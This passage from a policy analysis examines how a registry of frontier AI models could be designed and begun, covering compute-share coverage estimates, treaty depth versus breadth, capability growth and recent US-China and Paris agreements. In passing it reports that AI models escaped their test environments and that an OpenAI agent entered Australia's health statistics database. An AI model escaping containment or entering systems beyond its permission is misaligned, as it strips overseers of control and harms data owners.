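McKernon and colleagues credit international organisations with "wider scope", which could mean that more states belong, that the register covers more of the world's frontier AI, or that each entry reveals more. These can differ widely. The UN arms register, for example, covers most of the arms trade even though many UN members don't report to it.

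### How much each register would cover

Coverage is the sum, over all member states, of each state's share of frontier AI multiplied by its rate of compliance:

Coverage = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

A state adds s × r to the register's coverage, where s is its share of the world's frontier models or computing power and r is the proportion of that share for which someone files an entry. A state with 10% of the world's frontier models whose companies register four out of five of them adds 8 percentage points. A state outside the register normally adds nothing.

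The newest estimates of each country's share of AI compute come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. Using customs records, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

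No such register exists, so the compliance rates in the table are assumptions. They are set at 80% wherever filing is compulsory and lower where it is voluntary.

| Register | US rate (72% of compute) | China rate (10%) | Rate elsewhere (18%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 members, without the US and China | 0 | 0 | 80% | 14% |
| The US and China only | 80% | 80% | 0 | 66% |
| All states, voluntary filing | 30% | 20% | 40% | 31% |

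On these assumptions, the two-member register covers more than four times as much as the 190-member one. It would still cover slightly more even if its compliance rate fell to 25% and every company in the other 190 countries filed perfectly.

The result for voluntary filing depends mostly on American companies. Raising their filing rate by ten points adds 7.2 points to coverage, compared with 1.8 points for the same increase in all the smaller AI countries together and one point for China. If the American rate exceeded about 78%, the voluntary register would cover more than the two-member one. That isn't impossible, since several leading American developers answered the G7's voluntary questionnaire, but they would be much less willing to file a form for each new model.

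If the other 190 countries joined the two-member register on the same compulsory terms, coverage would rise from 66% to 80%. China contributes only 8 points of that, but its participation is important because the United States would have little reason to open its entries to other governments if its main rival stayed out.

#### How reliable the shares are

China's share is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by then. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute and would raise its share to roughly 8%. Epoch AI's May 2025 count gave China 15% of the performance of the world's large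 AI clusters and the United States about three-quarters. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound because there is so little information about China's computing sites.

These differences barely affect the comparison. If China's share were 15% and the smaller AI countries had 13%, the two-member register would cover 70% and the 190-member register 10%.

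The difference between where chips are and who owns them matters more for the design. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad. If each member state listed the chips on its own territory, the register would miss those sites unless the host countries joined. If each listed its own companies' chips, the American government could account for most of the world's AI compute by collecting entries from five firms.

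Compute is also only a rough guide to where frontier models come from. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the leading developers use less than half of all AI compute. The writer Dror Poleg used Epoch's database of notable models to chart estimated training compute by country, splitting multinational models equally between their home countries. In August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of this training compute. By this measure, the 190-member register would contain hardly any frontier models.

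#### Reaching companies in other countries

The formula assumes that only companies from member countries file, but foreign companies could file too. A 190-member register could require developers to file before selling frontier models in member countries, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems. If developers filed for half of the American share to keep access to those markets, coverage would rise from 14% to about 50%.

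The one-half is also an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. Such a rule would miss models that American companies use only internally, and it would weaken if large markets such as the EU or India gave in to US pressure. Even so, this shared bargaining power is one of the better arguments for wide membership.

### How much an entry reveals

A register can have high coverage and still contain very little information. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produces over 90% of notable models, and the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Their developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset size and parameter counts. McKernon and colleagues' form includes fields for the amount of data and the number of parameters, so the most important registrants would have to file facts they now keep secret.

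The formula can include a third factor, the share of useful fields that an entry fills. Suppose the two-member register covers 66% of frontier AI and its entries fill half of the fields. It would then hold about 33% of the information that governments want. If a register of all states covered 80% but its members had agreed to fill only a third of the fields, it would hold about 27%. This calculation unrealistically treats every field as equally useful, when a test result is more useful than a postal address. But it shows how a register could gain members and lose information if negotiators shortened the form to attract them.

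### Does breadth cost depth?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether larger agreements have to demand less. In 1980 Arild Underdal proposed what is now called the law of the least ambitious programme. He argued that if an agreement needs everyone's consent, and each state considers only its own gains, the members will do no more than the least enthusiastic member will accept.

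Suppose China would accept a form with up to three fields, the United States four, the EU twelve and Kenya twenty. If they all have to agree on one form, it will have three fields.

Underdal later added that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. In the example, China sets the limit whether the register has two members or 193, so excluding Kenya would not add any fields. A new member makes the register shallower only if it is both reluctant and able to block the agreement. A register of the two leading AI powers could therefore be very shallow.

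Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe several situations in which the law fails. Members may vote by majority, although this is less common than the written rules suggest. In one database of environmental agreements, the formal rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but in practice members used one or the other in 79%. Reluctant states can also give way. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least ambitious. The others compensated Britain's allies until it had no allies left, and it then made concessions.

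Requiring unanimity can also protect an ambitious rule once members have adopted it, because a single member that supports it can veto its repeal. A detailed registration form might be hard to agree on but equally hard to shorten later. But a dissatisfied government could still leave or stop filing.

#### Why high compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This became the usual definition in the debate. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even without punishments, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

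High compliance with a treaty may mean only that the treaty required little. Governments choose what to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Similarly, a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. A school board member who didn't know about the switch might wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

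Downs and colleagues illustrate the need for enforcement with a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of only two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

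Their example of successful enforcement resembles what McKernon and colleagues wanted from business customers. Early limits on the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. Later rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

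An AI register's compliance rate therefore depends partly on what developers have to report. They might file 95% of the entries if the form required only facts already on their websites, and far fewer if it required them to report failed safety tests. Coverage would look excellent in the first case, but governments would learn almost nothing.

Downs and colleagues also suggested that a group could cooperate more deeply by admitting only states that would rarely need to break its rules. They thought this might explain why many deep agreements have few members and many large ones are shallow. But they said nobody knew whether states really have to choose between deep cooperation and a large membership.

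#### Different duties for different members

Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow the same policy. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a single limit. The sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing states join, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is stricter. But a treaty can set a separate limit for each member, and then a reluctant state can have a lenient limit without giving the others a reason to pollute more.

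In one of Gilligan's numerical examples, including a reluctant state makes a treaty deeper as well as broader. Without a treaty, four states each produce one unit of pollution and the fifth, the reluctant one, produces two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.18. If the four cleaner states exclude the fifth, the total is 3.47, because the fifth pollutes as much as before and the other four make smaller cuts.

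The model is limited here because it assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. In the example, the fifth state would be better off outside. Gilligan also accepts that the trade-off can return when the whole purpose of an agreement is a common policy, as with a shared currency.

An AI register falls between these cases. It needs common definitions of a model and of training compute, or officials can't compare the entries. The amount of detail can differ, so every state could file a short core entry while those with frontier developers added test results and security measures. The difficulty is deciding which states get the lighter duties. In Gilligan's example, the dirtiest state cuts its pollution by only a third, while three of the others cut theirs by almost nine-tenths. Any cut in pollution helps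 everyone, so this is still a good bargain. But if a register gave the United States the shortest form to win its consent, it would hold the least detail on the country with most of the frontier models.

#### What the statistics show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) ran the most direct statistical test, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* They checked the texts of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all countries for certain features, and counted each one's ratifications up to 2006. They used a negative binomial regression, which is suited to counts, and controlled for the type of problem and how long each treaty had been open.

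| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | About 7.5 times as many |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

So demanding treaties do lose some members, but governments don't seem to avoid monitoring or enforcement in themselves. That is encouraging for a register that outsiders would verify. However, Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had monitoring, not how strict it was, and they warn that most of these provisions may exist in name only. Their data would treat a clause that lets a secretariat read national reports the same as one that lets inspectors into OpenAI. The data also leave out treaties that negotiators never finished,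 perhaps because the monitoring was too strict.

The very large effect of aid to developing countries should be read with caution, since governments may include such aid mainly in treaties they already expect the whole world to join. But a positive effect on membership is consistent with the demands for computing power and training at the Bridgetown summit. Aid would probably attract many members to an AI register but add little to its coverage, because few of those countries host frontier developers.

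Later evidence suggests that the trade-off may appear as an organisation grows. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, used a standard model of trade between pairs of countries to estimate how much membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased that trade. The effect was largest in 1995, when the WTO opened with about 98 members in their data. By 2005, with about 148 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They found a similar decline under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, but in their strictest test the pattern held only for the WTO.

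Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let any member block new rules or interfere with enforcement. By December 2019, American vetoes had left the WTO's appeals body with one of the three judges it needed to hear a case. Membership grew while much else in world trade changed, so their study can't fully separate the effects of membership growth from those of time. If they are right about the cause, a register could admit many members without becoming shallower, as long as no single member could block updates.

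### One central register or several

States could also spread AI registration across several organisations with different members. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single global AI body with a set of smaller ones, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A single body makes participation cheaper for poor countries and campaign groups, which cannot afford to send people to many meetings or file reports with many secretariats. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The agreement to protect the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy.

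The main drawback is that agreement is slow, and having many parties makes it slower. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect especially long talks when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the others, and when companies know much more about it than governments. Both are true of AI. While negotiators argue, the leading developers can establish their own practices as the norm.

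A central body can also cope badly with pressure or change. Lobbyists have to win over only one organisation, although in a patchwork only powerful groups can send representatives everywhere. If a prominent global body failed, governments might lose confidence in later and better proposals. One that survived without achieving much could be just as harmful, because governments would have an excuse not to replace it. A patchwork fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

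A worldwide AI register would also be fragile, because most of its coverage would depend on the United States. If every state joined and compliance were 80%, the register would cover 80% of the world's AI compute. If the United States then left, coverage would fall to 22%, even if the other 192 UN members kept filing. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Negotiators could likewise weaken a register to attract the United States, which might then leave.

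Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body will probably have to choose between strong rules and a wide membership. Splitting the subject into separate agreements might avoid this, because powerful states could join some without accepting all of them. For AI, governments could have separate agreements on incidents, chips and models. The United States might join the agreement on incidents but refuse the one on models.

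Splitting the subject among several bodies lets powerful states move a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN's trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Cihon and colleagues therefore don't recommend either a central body or several separate ones in general. They advise governments to watch whether the existing bodies coordinate or conflict, and to give any central body expiry dates and regular renegotiation. Their historical cases illustrate what can go wrong, but they aren't a systematic sample, so they are weaker evidence of how often it does.

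### What members without frontier models contribute

The coverage formula gives almost no weight to Kenya or Barbados, but their people use foreign models, and their consent adds to a register's legitimacy. A government that helped design the form also has less reason to create a rival list with different questions, which would take up developers' time and make entries harder to compare.

Another reason for wider membership is access to information. A new member with no developers adds no entries, but its officials can read everyone else's. Before buying a product, a health ministry could check which model the supplier was using and what the developer had tested.

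These members can also supply information that exposes gaps in other countries' entries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. Finding the difference required both countries' figures, so a chip register would benefit from Malaysia's membership even if few of the chips stayed there.

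Finally, a wide membership leaves fewer places where a developer can avoid registration. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can already rent computing power outside China, which American export rules generally allow. If each state registered only the training runs on its own territory, a Chinese company could train a model in a non-member country without registering it anywhere.

Countries other than the United States and China already have enough chips for this to matter. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. The 18% outside those two countries is equivalent to 3.6 million. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 100,000 H100s would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that McKernon and colleagues proposed for frontier models. Those 100,000 chips are less than 3% of the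 total outside the two countries, although a developer would have to find that many in one place or connect several sites.

A registry could close off these havens without recruiting 190 members, because a developer can't quickly move a large training run to a country with no big data centres and little spare electricity. The most important members for this purpose are countries that have large data centres or are building them, such as the United Arab Emirates. But the list will grow as more countries build data centres, and a government may be easier to recruit before it has a local AI industry to protect.

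## Can registration begin before a worldwide agreement?

Parts of an AI registry can begin without a worldwide agreement, and a few already have. Researchers publish lists of notable models, the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and nine governments and nine companies promised in November 2026 to create a public repository of test results. None of these is a registry of frontier models. But waiting for all 193 UN members to agree is risky, because the models could change a great deal while governments negotiate.

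### What a two-year negotiation would cost

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. A two-year negotiation would therefore span about 6.7 doublings:

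Growth = 2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^6.7 ≈ 100

The best public models reached about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. A hundredfold increase would take them to 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

This assumes that the trend continues, and nobody knows if it will. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would put two years' growth between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could more than double or halve them.

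Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, though, each doubling in length added a fairly steady amount of difficulty.

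Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. But even if the doubling time were twice as long as METR's, task length would grow tenfold in two years.

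Growth like this would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. Suppose negotiators agreed in January 2027 to register every model with a time horizon of at least 27 hours, which only the best models would then meet. If METR's trend continued, by January 2029 every developer less than two years behind the leaders would have to register, and a register meant for frontier models would also include many ordinary ones.

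A fixed compute threshold could fail in the opposite way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needs 10^26 operations at the start of the talks would need about 10^25 at the end. Developers could then build equally capable models without reaching the threshold. McKernon and colleagues partly address this by requiring a new entry for any version released more than two years after its family first registered, even if it is no larger.

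Most of the form would go out of date much more slowly than the threshold. The table covers the six fields of the draft entry for Northlake's fictional model, on the assumption that the form stays the same for two years.

| Field | Is the question still useful? | When does the answer go out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | When the company changes its name or owner |
| Training compute | Yes, though officials must interpret the figure differently | When the developer trains the model further |
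| Location of training | Yes | When the developer trains it further at another site |
| Evaluation results | Yes, if the form does not prescribe particular tests | Quickly, as new tests and new uses appear |
| Security measures | Yes | Whenever the company changes them |
| Release date | Yes | Never |

Evaluation is the weakest field. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that benchmarks for current models were already obsolete. They avoid this problem in their form by having developers report which tests they ran, without naming specific tests.

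Waiting for a worldwide agreement could also leave more models unregistered. If a worldwide registry exempted all models that existed when it opened, as McKernon and colleagues proposed for national registries, every model released during the negotiations would be exempt.

### Databases that need no government's consent

Researchers can start a list without asking any government. They record what developers disclose in company announcements and technical papers, and estimate the rest. Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models this way, and the AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm.

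McKernon and colleagues used Epoch's list to choose their thresholds. The largest training dataset on it was an estimated 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, for Meta's Llama 3.1, so they set the data threshold about six times higher. They had to guess how many parameters a model uses at a time, because some developers kept that figure secret. They took the largest total parameter count on the list, 1.6 trillion, and assumed that the model used only a small part of it at once.

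That guess illustrates the main weakness of a researchers' database. It can be quick and cheap to build, but it depends on what companies choose to publish, and the leading developers now publish less about how they train their models. Researchers also can't make a company supply a missing figure or penalise it for a false one, and they may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally.

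After an official registry opened, these databases could still help officials check whether it was complete, which would be hard without an outside list. If researchers knew of 60 released models above the threshold and the registry contained 45, at least 15 would be missing, and officials could ask their developers why.

### National registries with a common format

McKernon and colleagues recommend that each government set up its own registry and design it to work with the others. Governments would first agree on a few technical points, such as what counts as a new model, how to measure compute, and how to number the entries. Each would then require filings under its own law. Later, they could exchange some of the information or accept each other's registrations.

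The first link between national registries could be a joint search page that shows only whether a model is registered. Governments could open it before agreeing on who may read the test results, because it would reveal only what the national pages already show. Northlake could use one identification number in Brazil, Japan and Canada, and a business in any of those countries could check it.

This approach makes coverage uneven. The United States has no federal registry, so Northlake would have no entry at home, and other countries would learn about its model only if they required filing before sale. National registries can also be slow to set up, as the EU's delays show. A president can start one faster by executive order, but the next president can end it, as happened to the American reporting rule in January 2025.

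The US government has instead turned to voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI and technology companies signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) links the accord to public pressure after AI models escaped their test environments. The accord is a poor substitute for a national registry because companies judge their own compliance and face no fine for breaking it. It is still some evidence that the administration, which opposes global governance, might tolerate voluntary filing by American companies.

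National institutes that test AI could prepare the common format. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU committed to building an international network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

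The network is useful to a registry mainly because its members work on tests. If they agreed on how to report results, an official in Nairobi could compare entries from different countries. They could reach much of that agreement through technical cooperation, without a treaty. But the network cannot make a developer file anything, and a common way to report tests would not settle which models must be registered.

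### A deal between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, moved quickly once their leaders were already due to meet. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings about AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House announced the result on 25 September 2026, the last day of the visit. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that both governments had confirmed they would create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November.

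The United States and China left most of the details for later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

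The White House calls its talks with China a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference could become a practical problem because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its SI models, and officials can't do that consistently until they know which models the term covers.

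On 11 November, Bessent said he hoped to go beyond a hotline and exchange standards for testing large models with China, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, though China's public summary did not mention such checks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A register of models would do little to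 verify that promise, because keeping it depends on how an army uses a model.

An incident channel could still grow into a small registry. A useful warning has to identify the model, its developer and someone who can answer questions, and the two governments could exchange those details in advance for every model the channel covered. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks cooperation could start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow it.

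The main disadvantage of a purely bilateral arrangement is that it would leave everyone else out. Australia, whose health statistics database an OpenAI agent had entered, would have no right to an alert. The arrangement would also depend on the wider relationship between the two powers. The United States tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the September summit extended the countries' trade truce by only two months. A registry needs updates for years, and either government could stop sending them during a dispute over tariffs or chips.

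### The Paris Declaration and other small groups

A small group of willing states can write the rules and invite others to join later. The clearest recent example is the declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron obtained at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead reports six countries and ten companies.

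In the promise closest to a registry, the signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create "a publicly accessible shared repository". The repository could include stress-test results, benchmarking tools and methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Developers also committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

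If each result named the model and version, the repository would become a partial public register. It would include some American models without the US government's consent, because their developers signed for themselves. Including these models matters a great deal for coverage, since the nine governments host only a small share of the world's AI computing power. But Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

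The repository would also have gaps that a registry is meant to prevent, because a model would appear only if someone had tested it and considered the findings fit to publish. The declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive, who will run the repository or when it will open. McKernon and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which the public believes a model is safe because it passed tests that could not detect its dangers. A repository of mostly reassuring results could have that effect.

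CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as too weak, Stanciuc reports. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, so a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. It also sets no penalty for publishing nothing. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents, but they commit only to "exploring" whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

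This criticism is fair, although a registry does not need risk limits to be useful. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left safety standards out of theirs. The missing penalty is the more serious problem. The nine governments could partly fix it by refusing to buy a frontier model for their own offices unless its developer had filed a complete set of results. Journal editors filled the clinical trials register in a similar way, by refusing to publish unregistered studies. The declaration does not require the governments to do this, but they would not need anyone else's permission.

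### A framework with rules that are easier to change

Another option is to agree on the principles first and put the details in technical annexes, which Singapore's suggestion of a framework convention would allow. The main treaty might require members to register frontier models and protect the information, while an annex would set the threshold and list the fields. Members could then update the annex without ratifying a new treaty.

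Shipping has a well-tested procedure for such changes, called tacit acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members explicitly accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever did. Under the 1974 convention, amendments to most technical rules take effect on a fixed date after adoption unless enough members object, and a government that doesn't respond counts as having accepted. An amendment is blocked if more than a third of the members object, or if the objecting members have at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

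The same system would need changes for AI, because amending the shipping rules normally takes at least 18 months, including a year for objections and six months before the change takes effect. On METR's trend, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. The EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold, which usually allows three months for objections, is a closer fit.

A version of the tonnage rule for AI would let members with half the world's AI computing power block an amendment. The United States hosts about 72%, so it could block one alone. Without the rule, other members could lower the threshold against American wishes. But under the shipping convention, an amendment doesn't bind a state that objects to it, so the United States could keep the old threshold for its own developers. The register would then have two thresholds, and most frontier models would fall under the older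 one.

Members could also change an annex by majority vote, with no right to opt out. This would keep the rules uniform, but states would have to agree to give up more control before joining. That could make the first agreement harder to reach. Either way, fast amendments help only once the treaty is in force, and the 1974 shipping convention did not take effect until 1980.

### Objections to an early start

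Countries that had no part in writing the rules may refuse to follow them. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for nuclear control in 1946, and China has criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology. An AI register designed in Paris or Washington could provoke the same reaction.

A treaty negotiated by a small group of states can still gain wide membership. Only about 40 states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nearly every state joined it. It applied the same rules to everyone, and members restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The growth of the Call for Control is weaker evidence because signing it required so little of states. Founders of an AI register could make other states more likely to join by giving later members an equal vote on the annexes. The Center on International Cooperation also raises the possibility that the UN's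 processes on AI could provide a place to bring separate efforts together.

A related worry is that early registers will use incompatible formats. Proposals differed even within one country. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed updates twice a year. The same month, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required quarterly reports, including developers' plans for the next six months.

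Some differences between registers are easy to reconcile later. A common search page can link separate registers, as it did for clinical trials, and officials can convert dates or units of compute automatically. But if one country counts only the compute from a model's first training run and another includes all later training, the first country's figure will be too low, and officials can't correct it later if nobody collected the missing data. Governments therefore need to agree early on a few definitions, even if they leave the rest of the form open.

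Early choices can also be hard to undo. The Arms Trade Treaty kept all seven of the UN arms register's weapon categories, which were by then more than 20 years old, and added small arms as an eighth. An AI register that began with compute as its measure might keep it long after compute had stopped being a good guide to capability.

The arms example is partly reassuring because negotiators added what was missing, and the space register also went from a voluntary list to a treaty obligation. But adding a category is probably easier than removing one that some members depend on. An expiry date for each threshold would help, because an outdated figure would lapse unless members renewed it. Waiting would also limit later choices, because developers would keep reporting in their own formats, and their customers and national regulators would get used to those formats.
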